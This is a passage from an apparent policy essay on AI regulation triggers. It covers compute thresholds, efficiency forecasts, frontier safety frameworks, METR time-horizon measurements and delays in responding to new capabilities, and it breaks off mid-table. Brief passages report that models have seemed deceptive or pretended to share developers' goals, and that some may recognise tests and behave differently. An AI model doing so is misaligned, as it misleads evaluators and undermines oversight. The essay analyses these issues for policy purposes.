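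Compute thresholds also don't account for what a model is for. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 includes three video generators (OpenAI's Sora and two versions of Google's Veo). These could help someone commit fraud but would hardly help anyone build a bomb. A much smaller model trained on genetic data might help someone design a pathogen. Biden's order tried to address this with a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

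### How many models cross the line

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many models would exceed each compute threshold. They assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that 40% of it would go to training models for release, falling to 30% in 2027. They divided this training compute among large and small models in the proportions they had found for 2017 to 2023.

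| Threshold | Known models, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Epoch AI's forecast, published in May 2025, was higher in the short run. Epoch expected about ten models above 10^26 by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80.

So far these forecasts look too high. According to CSIS, Epoch AI's database contained three models above 10^26 in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5). If the count had grown at a constant percentage rate from two in April 2025 to the 81 that Kumar and Manning forecast, it would have reached about six by then.

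But the count of three is almost certainly incomplete. The newest of the three came out in July 2025, so the count includes nothing from the ten months before CSIS made it. CSIS also found only about 15 models between 10^25 and 10^26, although Epoch AI had already listed 33 above 10^25 in mid-2025 and named another 22 that it couldn't rule out. Epoch AI had no numerical estimate for eight of the 33 and included them because they performed well and their developers had enough chips. Nobody outside the companies can say how accurate the forecasts have been.

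If there really are fewer huge models than expected, a lack of chips is probably not the reason. Kumar and Manning combined two growth estimates, the more cautious of which had the world's stock of AI compute growing 2.25-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Companies may instead be using more of their chips to serve customers and to run experiments, which Transformer describes as a heavy investment.

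If the forecasts are too high, that would fit the Metaculus tournament, where people also overestimated computing power. This is a fairly minor mistake for a regulator, who would have more staff than she needs. It would be worse if she planned for 80 models and had 300 in 2028.

### How long the number keeps its meaning

How long a compute threshold corresponds to the same level of capability depends on how fast developers learn to achieve that capability with less compute. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months (95% interval of 5 to 14 months), which is nearly a threefold improvement each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year and an estimate of threefold from *The Price of Progress* (2025).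 These two figures give Epoch's finding only limited support, because Amodei was guessing and the estimate from *The Price of Progress* is based on the cost of running models.

Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the yearly improvement may be tenfold or more, though relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also says better training data may explain most of the improvement. The highest figure is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by MIRI, an institute that studies extreme risks from AI. The table shows what each rate would mean for a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today.

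| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after three years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (halving every 14 months) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 10^23 | 1 year |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

It is hard to believe that a 60-fold yearly rate of improvement could last three years. If it did, a single A100 chip could do in less than three weeks, with 4.6 × 10^20 operations, what would now take half a million A100s a week.

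Still, MIRI's essay measures something that matters more for a threshold. Epoch AI's 2.8-fold figure covers improvements in pre-training. The essay tracks which model reached each level of ability with the least compute, so it also captures what later developers gain from better post-training and from learning from earlier models. A rule about dangerous abilities has to cover those developers too. A commenter on the LessWrong version thought that 60-fold was too high for this kind of catching up and threefold too low, which seems right. A lawmaker who plans on threefold therefore probably overestimates how long the threshold will last.

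Even if the compute needed for a given ability falls only threefold a year, an ability that would have taken 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 will take about 10^24 when Illinois's audits begin in January 2028. A developer could then build a model with that ability using a tenth of the compute that triggers the European rules.

### Ability that training compute leaves out

Some ways of making a model more capable add little or nothing to its training compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's capability as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A model just below the EU's threshold could then perform as well as an unimproved model trained with up to 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

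A developer or user can also use more compute when running the model, known as inference compute. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 × 10^15 operations to write 10,000 tokens, less than a billionth of what it took to train, so a user can easily let a model reason for longer or ask it the same thing many times. If a model breaks into a computer system on 2% of attempts, a hundred independent attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success. Ansari suggests, using illustrative rather than measured figures, that a task that takes 10^26 training FLOP in one pass might take only 10^24 with enough inference compute. Repeated attempts help much less when nobody can quickly check which one worked, as with most laboratory advice.

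Ansari reviewed thresholds in the EU, the United States and Britain, and none of them bases a duty on inference compute. A law could hardly add inference compute to the training total, because nobody knows at the time of training how long people will later let the model run before it answers.

Distillation means training a small model on a larger model's answers. The small model can learn much of what the large one knows for a fraction of the compute. The EU's rules count the compute used to generate those answers, but this is much less than the compute used to train the larger model. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap reasoning model R1 in January 2025, New York's legislators wrote an early draft of the RAISE Act that explicitly covered distilled models whose compute cost at least $5 million. CSIS thinks they probably dropped this provision because developers might find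 another way to make small models powerful, and the law would not cover those models.

In model expansion, a developer enlarges a model it has already trained and then trains it further, which takes less new compute than starting again. If a law counted only the compute used in the latest run, the expanded model could fall below the threshold. The Illinois bill avoids this by counting compute from the original training run together with compute from later modifications.

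Heim and Koessler think compute thresholds are difficult to evade, because a developer who cuts training compute usually gets a weaker model. This is true if the developer changes nothing else, and building the best possible model still takes a great deal of compute. But a developer who only wants to match last year's best model has several ways to do so with much less.

### A filter before the tests

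Sara Hooker draws on these problems in her case against compute thresholds. In Ansari's summary, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore how people use a model after training.

Heim and Koessler accept that efficiency gains weaken the link between compute and capability, and that some small models are dangerous. They reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of a threshold, which they would use only as a first filter before capability evaluations determine the safeguards. They would let a law require some precautions as soon as a model crosses the threshold, provided developers can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

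Testing the models above a threshold is a good answer to the objection that thresholds cover too many models, because the developer of a harmless model has no further duties after the tests. But dangerous models below the threshold are never tested, so Hooker's critique is strongest for small models.

The threshold should be low and its duties light if only the first mistake is easy to fix. By Kumar and Manning's median forecast, lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would cover 84 more models by the end of 2028. If a first check cost $50,000 per model, checking them all would cost $4.2 million. The checks would be worth the money if together they had more than a 0.4% chance of preventing a disaster costing $1 billion, which several American laws treat as catastrophic. If each check cost $1 million, the chance would have to be above 8.4%.

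The EU combines a low threshold with fairly heavy duties. The developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has to evaluate it, reduce its risks and protect it from theft, which costs far more than sending a notification. Heim and Koessler consider the European law largely consistent with their advice, since evaluations still determine most of the safeguards. But their argument supports the duty to notify more strongly than the other duties.

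### The 2026 dispute over 10^25

David Sacks began campaigning against the 10^25 threshold before Amodei's November essay. On October 17 he wrote that some ideas in a bill drafted by Anthropic could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

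His claim that the frontier is a hundred times higher than the threshold is plausible, though nobody outside the companies can confirm it. The estimate for Grok 4 is 50 times the threshold. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative was still asking whether anyone would train a model with 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the threshold, before June 2027. If the largest runs have kept growing at Epoch AI's long-run rate of 4.6-fold a year since Grok 4 came out, they now use about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, or 400 times the threshold.

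A model can be far behind the frontier and still be dangerous. Sacks could point out that OpenAI's original GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and that anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B, and neither has caused a known catastrophe. This is evidence about those models, but much weaker evidence about a new model with the same compute, because efficiency has improved since. If efficiency triples each year, a developer using 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 can achieve what would have taken about 6 × 10^26 FLOP when GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

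Developers behind the frontier are sometimes close to it in ability. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was only six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Many open-weight developers have less compute than the leading laboratories, though the comparison doesn't show how much compute these models used.

There is little sign that a 10^25 FLOP threshold burdens small firms now. The models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list came from companies such as Google, Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance and Saudi Aramco. The smallest developers on it, such as Mistral and Inflection, had raised hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Amodei said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Its training used an estimated 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which suggests that 10^25 FLOP cost roughly $10 million.

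Sacks's warning is more persuasive because it includes the word "eventually". If the price of computation falls by 30% a year, a run that cost $10 million in 2024 will cost $2.4 million in 2028, which many start-ups could afford. Kumar and Manning add that European duties could also apply to companies that modify a covered model. A start-up that fine-tunes a large open-weight model might then have to comply even though its own training run was tiny.

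Defenders of compute thresholds say these rules spare small developers. Models that use more compute cost more to train, so a threshold puts the burden on the developers who can best afford it, which Heim and Koessler count as an advantage. They concede that the burden will spread to smaller developers as computation gets cheaper, and give this as a reason to raise the threshold over time.

The state laws address the problem more directly with revenue tests. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that the Illinois law applies only to the very largest developers and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, which suggests that they don't expect compliance to be hard. Small rivals don't have to pay for the law's audits, so the law doesn't fit well with Sacks's suspicion that large companies sometimes support a rule because it hurts smaller rivals more.

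Revenue is also a flawed proxy, because a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing would fall below the $500 million threshold, however dangerous its model was. Illinois would still require it to report incidents. Even so, adding a revenue test to a 10^25 threshold would address most of Sacks's complaint about start-ups while still letting a regulator see models between 10^25 and 10^27.

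### Too broad and too narrow at once

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Critics had argued that this threshold could come to cover routine models while missing smaller ones with dangerous abilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Newsom gave a similar reason for his veto, writing that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as those the bill covered.

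A fixed threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time because the two problems have different causes. It becomes too broad as computation gets cheaper, more developers use it, and people learn that models of a certain size are harmless. It becomes too narrow as developers become more efficient, distil large models into small ones, and use more computation for inference.

Even when these errors cancel out in the number of models covered, the rule can still miss dangerous models. Suppose a regulator expects 20 dangerous models and finds 20 models above the threshold. If 15 of those are harmless and 15 dangerous models are below the threshold, the total is right, but the rule covers only a quarter of the dangerous models. Raising the threshold would remove some of the harmless models but might also exclude more dangerous ones.

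Lowering a compute threshold every year to keep up with efficiency would soon overwhelm the regulator. If efficiency tripled each year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^23 within three years. By May 2025, Epoch AI had already found at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23.

Kumar and Manning also studied a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which a small agency could handle. But if the largest runs grow 4.6-fold a year while the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, the ratio between the two grows about 14-fold a year. An ability that takes exactly the threshold's compute today would then take about a 190th of the threshold's compute in two years.

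Whether that matters depends on the danger. Heim and Koessler note that a threshold can reasonably rise as society gets better at withstanding attacks. This could work for hacking, because defenders can use last year's models to find and fix the weaknesses those models would exploit. It would work much less well for biological weapons, because a model that can help someone make one stays dangerous until vaccines and other defences can counter the weapon, even if much more capable models have since been released.

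## How capability triggers work and whether they fire in time

A regulator who tests what each model can do avoids many of these errors, because a test can show that a small model is capable or that a large one is harmless. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, worked with METR to turn this idea into a policy that AI companies could adopt. He later explained it in the Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. By the end of 2025 twelve companies had these policies, which researchers call frontier safety frameworks.

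### From a harm to a safeguard

Karnofsky's main example is a model that helps a novice make a chemical or biological weapon. Turning that fear into a trigger takes six steps:

1. Name the harm. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, looks for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. A man-made epidemic would qualify.
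2. Name the ability that would enable it. Here, the model can advise someone who has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. Its advice is good enough to give this person more than, say, a 10% chance of making and releasing the weapon.
3. Choose tests for that ability, such as laboratory exercises with a harmless substitute.
4. Set a pass mark, with a safety margin below the level that would be dangerous.
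5. Repeat the tests at stated intervals. Anthropic's 2025 policy required new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for efficiency gains) or six months' worth of further fine-tuning.
6. Apply the safeguard once a model reaches the mark. The developer has to stop users from getting the advice and terrorists from stealing the weights. If it can't, it should not release the model or even store it.

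Choosing the tests is the hardest step. Karnofsky suggests first having a human expert stand in for the AI. Some volunteers would get the expert's help by chat, while others would work without it. Researchers could see where an adviser helps most and turn the chats into quick tests for models. They could also check whether the threat is real, since novices might fail even with an expert's advice.

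Test results can understate or overstate a model's abilities. A model that fails might succeed with different instructions, extra training or better tools, so testers have to try hard to get its best performance. A model might also pass because it memorised similar problems from its training data.

Most tests are also much easier than the real task, so they stop being useful once models can pass them. Karnofsky therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. In one, the model would guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model passed, he would assume it might well have the dangerous ability, because no better test would be left.

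### The May 2025 activation

Anthropic applied a trigger of this kind on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory safety levels for dangerous microbes. Anthropic's earlier models had all needed only level 2. Level 3 was for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use weapons of mass destruction.

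Anthropic announced that it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but that it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In one of its trials, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model as with the internet alone. This result gave little reassurance, although a good plan on paper is far from a working weapon.

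The company then added two sets of safeguards. Separate models called classifiers monitored conversations and blocked a narrow range of questions about such weapons. More than a hundred security controls made the weights harder to steal. One required two people to approve certain kinds of access, and another limited how fast data could leave the company's systems. Anthropic kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which it released the same day, at level 2.

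Two months later, OpenAI similarly applied its stronger biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can use a computer, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

In both cases the company acted on uncertainty, without having observed the dangerous capability. They therefore don't support the view that rules should wait until someone observes such a capability. They are closer to the opposite policy, in which the developer has to show that the capability is absent.

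Acting on doubt makes a trigger fire earlier but also makes it less precise. The Carnegie Endowment primer acknowledges that it will probably never be possible to completely rule out a dangerous ability in a model. A trigger that fired whenever such an ability couldn't be ruled out would therefore cover every capable model, so someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable, as Anthropic did for its own product in May 2025.

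Anthropic could apply its safeguards without waiting for proof that they were needed, because most customers never ask about nerve agents and blocking those questions did little harm to its business. If the trigger had required Anthropic to stop training new models, a false alarm would have done far more harm, and the company would have had a strong reason to decide that ambiguous results fell short of the trigger.

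### What the companies have loosened

A company can also change its framework. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Anthropic made a smaller change, which took effect eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) no longer required level 3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders.

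Anthropic made the largest change to its policy on February 24, 2026. Until then, it had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends to the industry. According to MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a summary of the company's announcement, Anthropic considered the requirements of the higher safety levels practically impossible for one company to meet alone. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that the company had also found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected.

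Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, consists mainly of recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and rules for outside reviewers. An appendix now covers the safety levels on which the first version was built, and another covers commitments related to competitors.

Some people who favour triggers defend the new version. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI says that honesty about a company's constraints is better than promises the company won't keep, and it values the reports and the roadmap for their transparency. But it notes that they still rely largely on the company's own reporting, and it fears that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

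Weaker promises also put less pressure on the company that makes them. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by one of the people who developed the original idea, describes the idea's first goal as making developers work urgently on safeguards. If a company has promised not to train a model with some ability until a safeguard exists, its staff have to build the safeguard or stop, but they can continue without the safeguard if the company has only recommended this rule to the industry.

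A legislature could stop a company from changing its trigger by writing the trigger into law. But a law would not make the thresholds less ambiguous or give one country power over developers elsewhere.

### Vague thresholds

The early frameworks defined their thresholds in words that careful readers could easily interpret differently. Karnofsky's sketch quotes the thresholds of all three leading companies. Google DeepMind's was a model "capable of significantly enabling a non-expert" to develop a known biological threat. OpenAI's was "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone with basic training. Anthropic's was access that would "substantially increase" the risk of deliberate catastrophe. None of the companies explained in its framework how it had chosen its threshold.

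The wording was still a problem in December 2025, when Stelling, Murray and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54%.

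The total scores are hard to interpret because the criteria come from industries with decades of experience, and because the assessment covers what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. Its findings about particular clauses are more useful. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development. Several judged risk relative to their competitors, so they could all lower their standards together without breaking a promise.

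Vague wording in developers' frameworks matters more now that laws refer to them. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Such a law gives developers a reason to write frameworks that are hard to violate. A regulator who didn't want to name the test and the score could at least require the developer to name them before it trains the model.

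### Choosing the ability is a forecast

Even a perfectly precise trigger can name the wrong ability, because choosing the ability requires forecasts. One of Karnofsky's criteria is that the ability "might emerge relatively soon". Another concerns damage, so someone has to predict how much harm the ability would do, given everything people would do to protect themselves. These forecasts count against the third premise of the case against fixed thresholds, which is that a trigger tied to an observed capability needs no forecast of the kind experts get wrong.

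The damage from AI-enabled fraud is hard to predict because it depends on how banks respond. A forecaster could reasonably expect enormous losses from a model that is very good at swindling people, but after the first incidents banks would probably spend more on detecting fraud, perhaps using the same kind of AI, and might prevent most of the damage. Karnofsky therefore gives fraud as an example of a risk that may not deserve a trigger. He could be wrong, and no test of the model would reveal the mistake, because such tests don't measure what banks will do.

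Developers disagree about which abilities should count as triggers. Karnofsky lists six, including helping with weapons, finding software vulnerabilities, automating AI research and making mass persuasion much cheaper. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The two companies had access to much the same public research, so they probably disagreed about what persuasive models would do to society.

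The most serious mistake would be to miss a danger altogether. A trigger for biological weapons will not fire when a model learns a different dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero on plans for identifying unknown risks.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a trigger that someone might have written in 2020 to pause AI development if a model seemed deceptive or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done these things or come close, and no pause followed. The essay concludes that companies should pause now. But the imagined trigger may have been a bad one, because the behaviour turned out to be less dangerous in weak models than people would have expected in 2020. Either way, writing a good trigger in 2020 would have required a good forecast.

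Triggers still require less foresight than a schedule of dates. The experts' five-year error about the virology test would not have delayed a rule tied to the test itself. The primer adds that different dangers often require the same safeguard. Protecting a model's weights from theft is useful whether the thief wants help with a virus, a cyberattack or something nobody has foreseen. Lawmakers can therefore choose some safeguards well even if they choose the wrong ability as the trigger. The third premise holds for dates but not for the choice of dangers.

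### How METR estimates a time horizon

Whether a capability trigger fires in time depends partly on how well people can measure the capability. METR's time horizon is one of the most carefully studied measures of AI capability, so it illustrates the difficulties well, although it mostly covers software work and doesn't cover weapons.

METR starts with a set of self-contained tasks that a computer can score. It pays skilled people to do them, typically about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

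log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A higher α means a more capable model, and β measures how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when that chance is 50%, so the time horizon is the t at which log₂ t equals α/β.

GPT-5's published horizons were 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.57, which means the odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.8 each time task length doubles. GPT-5 should therefore have about a 36% chance of success on a task of four and a half hours.

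The curve shows average performance, which hides a lot of variation between tasks. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model can thus be completely reliable at some tasks longer than its horizon, and the average will not show whether one of them is a way to break into a power company.

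### The autumn 2026 reanalyses

Two statistical studies in autumn 2026 checked how much METR's numbers depend on its methods. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate instead. The repeated attempts also provide less information than independent attempts would. If they were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

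Nguyen and Fithian also replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve, which better predicted results on unseen tasks. They found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A modest improvement can therefore take a model from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, but the next tenfold increase, to five hours, takes a much larger improvement.

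This mostly affects the estimates for older models, whose horizons were between two and 15 minutes. But nobody knows whether longer tasks contain another flat stretch. If they do, the time horizon could jump past a legal threshold even though models had hardly changed. An unusually steep stretch could have the opposite effect, with models improving a great deal while their time horizon barely moved. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

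In November ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis that focused on how long the tasks took people. Counting people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, and allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It remains untested whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could affect the doubling time too.

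The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves because many errors affect all the models alike. If METR's human times are all twice as long as they should be, every horizon is doubled too, but the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same. A legislator could therefore define a trigger relative to a named model, such as a horizon eight times as long as that model's on the same tasks.

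### Could anyone tell whether a trigger had been met?

Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a 50% time horizon above 24 hours. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model could be far below the threshold or well above it. A regulator would face the same uncertainty with any threshold in that interval.

Cotra gives several reasons for the wide interval. METR had few very long tasks, and the human completion times for those tasks were more often guesses. The model had also solved most of the tasks, leaving too few failures to show where its ability ended.

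The law would have to specify how to treat the uncertainty. It could require safeguards only when the whole interval is above 24 hours, which puts the burden of proof on the regulator. Or it could require them as soon as any part of the interval is above 24 hours, roughly as Anthropic's decision in May 2025 did. If the interval stayed as wide as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, the first rule would apply at a central estimate of about 54 hours and the second at about 4.4 hours. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, models would take about 13 months to get from one to the other, so the wording of the rule could matter more than the number in it.

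Better tests would narrow the interval, but they are getting expensive. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over $1 million. By November 2026, the best public models could complete half of tasks that take people 27 hours. At the current pace, they would be able to do the same for 32-hour tasks about a month later. Because the cost of timing people grows with the length of the tasks, a tester would have to spend about ten times more each year than the year before to keep up.

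In METR's November report, Kinniment and colleagues found that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Their update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones whose answers a computer can't simply check. In one open-ended task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. Human judges can keep such tests useful for longer, but judges disagree, and a developer could challenge their verdict in court.

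Cotra suspects the measure may break down for very long tasks. Most projects that take months consist of shorter pieces that a team can divide up, unlike debugging a single fault. If she is right, a model that can do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of almost any size, with some copies managing others. She doubts this would work completely, but a trigger set at 1,000 hours, for example, might still fire long after models could do 1,000 hours' worth of work.

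### A threshold that may already have been crossed

Anthropic's policy also has a trigger for AI that speeds up AI research. It applies when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. This is much more precise than "substantially increase" because it specifies a quantity and a number.

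In November 2026 people still disagreed about whether Anthropic had met the threshold. The company wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's assessment of the company that it already had. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's estimate of a doubling ranged from a factor of about 1.3 to three. The threshold is in the middle of that range.

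The threshold may also have been crossed months before outsiders learned of it, since METR found that the faster pace had begun around October 2025. Part of this delay is unavoidable, because nobody can measure a sustained rate of progress until it has lasted for a while. Anthropic's definition allows for this by including progress that the company expects. The trigger can then fire sooner, but it again depends on a forecast, and such forecasts have been poor. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

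### How far models get during a delay

A slow response matters more when the technology moves quickly. If the time horizon doubles every T months and the response takes D months, models' horizons will grow by a factor of 2^(D/T) before the safeguard begins. The table compares METR's November estimate of the doubling time, 3.6 months, with its earlier estimate of seven months (*METR Time Horizons*).

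| Delay | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.1-fold | 1.05-fold |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 18 months | 32-fold | 5.9-fold |

An 18-month delay is realistic, since Illinois will require its first audits about 18 months after the governor signed the law. If the best model had a 27-hour horizon when such a law passed, and the current pace continued, the best model when the duty began would have a horizon of about 860 hours, or more than five months of full-time work. At the older pace, the horizon would be about 160 hours, or four weeks.

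The pace could slow. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' compute, though METR's November figures showed no sign of one. A horizon 32 times as long also doesn't make a model 32 times as dangerous. Nguyen and Fithian's results show that equal multiples of the horizon don't even mean equal gains in ability. The calculation shows only that a law designed around the models that exist when it is written will later apply to very different ones.

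The delay matters most when a government waits for a dangerous ability to appear before it starts writing a rule. If the trigger is already law and the safeguards are ready, the remaining delay could be short. METR's evaluations usually take at least one or two weeks, and time horizons grow by less than a tenth in two weeks. Building a safeguard from scratch could take much longer. A developer that starts only when the trigger fires may need months to secure its model weights.

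Regulators also can't assume that an outside group will have tested every model. METR has limited staff and doesn't promise to cover every release. In 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it hadn't published a time horizon.

Some models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Developers also use new models internally before releasing them, so a safeguard that begins at release may start too late.

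### Ways to gain time

Regulators therefore cannot safely assume the fourth premise, that the observation comes early enough to act on. But they can make it true more often in several ways.

People who set triggers can choose a wider safety margin. Suppose a model with a 100-hour horizon would be dangerous in some field, and developers need six months to prepare the safeguards. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the trigger has to fire at about 32 hours. If the true horizon might be 2.3 times the measured one, the trigger should fire at about 14 hours instead, which is only about four months earlier at the current pace. The extra margin is a small burden if the safeguard is a filter on a few questions, but a large one if it is a halt to training.

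A margin isn't enough if the response is very slow. If the preparations took 18 months, the trigger would have to fire at about three hours, even without allowing for measurement error, and models passed that mark before the end of 2025.

Regulators can also set an earlier warning level with lighter duties. When a model reached it, the developer would have to test more often and start building the safeguards, but could still release the model. False alarms would then do much less harm, so regulators could set the level low. Google DeepMind's framework includes early warning tests of this kind, and in August 2025 the company reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached an alert threshold for help with weapons. But an early warning still depends on a rough forecast of how fast models will improve. Extrapolating trends has worked fairly well for such forecasts over a few months.

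Another option is to give outside evaluators deep access to a company. For its assessment of Anthropic, METR interviewed staff and saw measurements from training, benchmark scores of unreleased models and the company's own forecasts. This access mattered because, as Mowshowitz points out, the acceleration was hard to see in the public models alone. METR still didn't get a clear answer, because much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations", and both METR and the company's researchers were very unsure how to put it together.

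Anthropic could also redact anything in METR's report that was not already public, and said the redactions protected information that could help other developers. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings relied on the redacted material. A government inspector with a legal right to the evidence could examine all of it and keep commercial secrets confidential, which would serve a regulator better than a published report with gaps.

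The last option is to measure what AI does when people use it. A developer could track how much faster its research is going, and a regulator could count attempted attacks. These measures have no highest score, so models can't max them out as they do a set of tasks. They also avoid the gap between tidy tests and messy work that concerns Naam.

Some of these measures are much better than others. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, but this is weak evidence, since programmers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged their own speed. Cotra reaches a rough figure of ten by working backwards from the doubled pace of progress. This is also weak evidence, because it depends on simple assumptions about how labour and computing power combine to produce discoveries.

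Measuring effects in use works best for harms that build up through many small incidents, such as fraud. The primer recommends reacting to such risks as they appear and reserving triggers for discrete catastrophes. For an epidemic, the first measured effect could be the disaster itself, so a regulator would have to rely on tests, with wide margins and safeguards prepared in advance.

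## Rules that combine thresholds, tests and revision

Compute thresholds miss small dangerous models, and capability tests are expensive and often ambiguous. Most laws and bills therefore use more than one measure, and many include a procedure for changing the rule later. Each combination protects against some forecasting mistakes but not others.

### Compute first, tests second

In the simplest combination, proposed by Heim and Koessler, developers must test models above a compute threshold, and the test results determine which safeguards are required. This avoids treating every large model as dangerous.

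A hypothetical example illustrates the drawback. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year and 10 are dangerous. Eighty models are above the threshold, including 8 of the dangerous ones. The tests flag 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones.

| Rule | Models tested | Dangerous models found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
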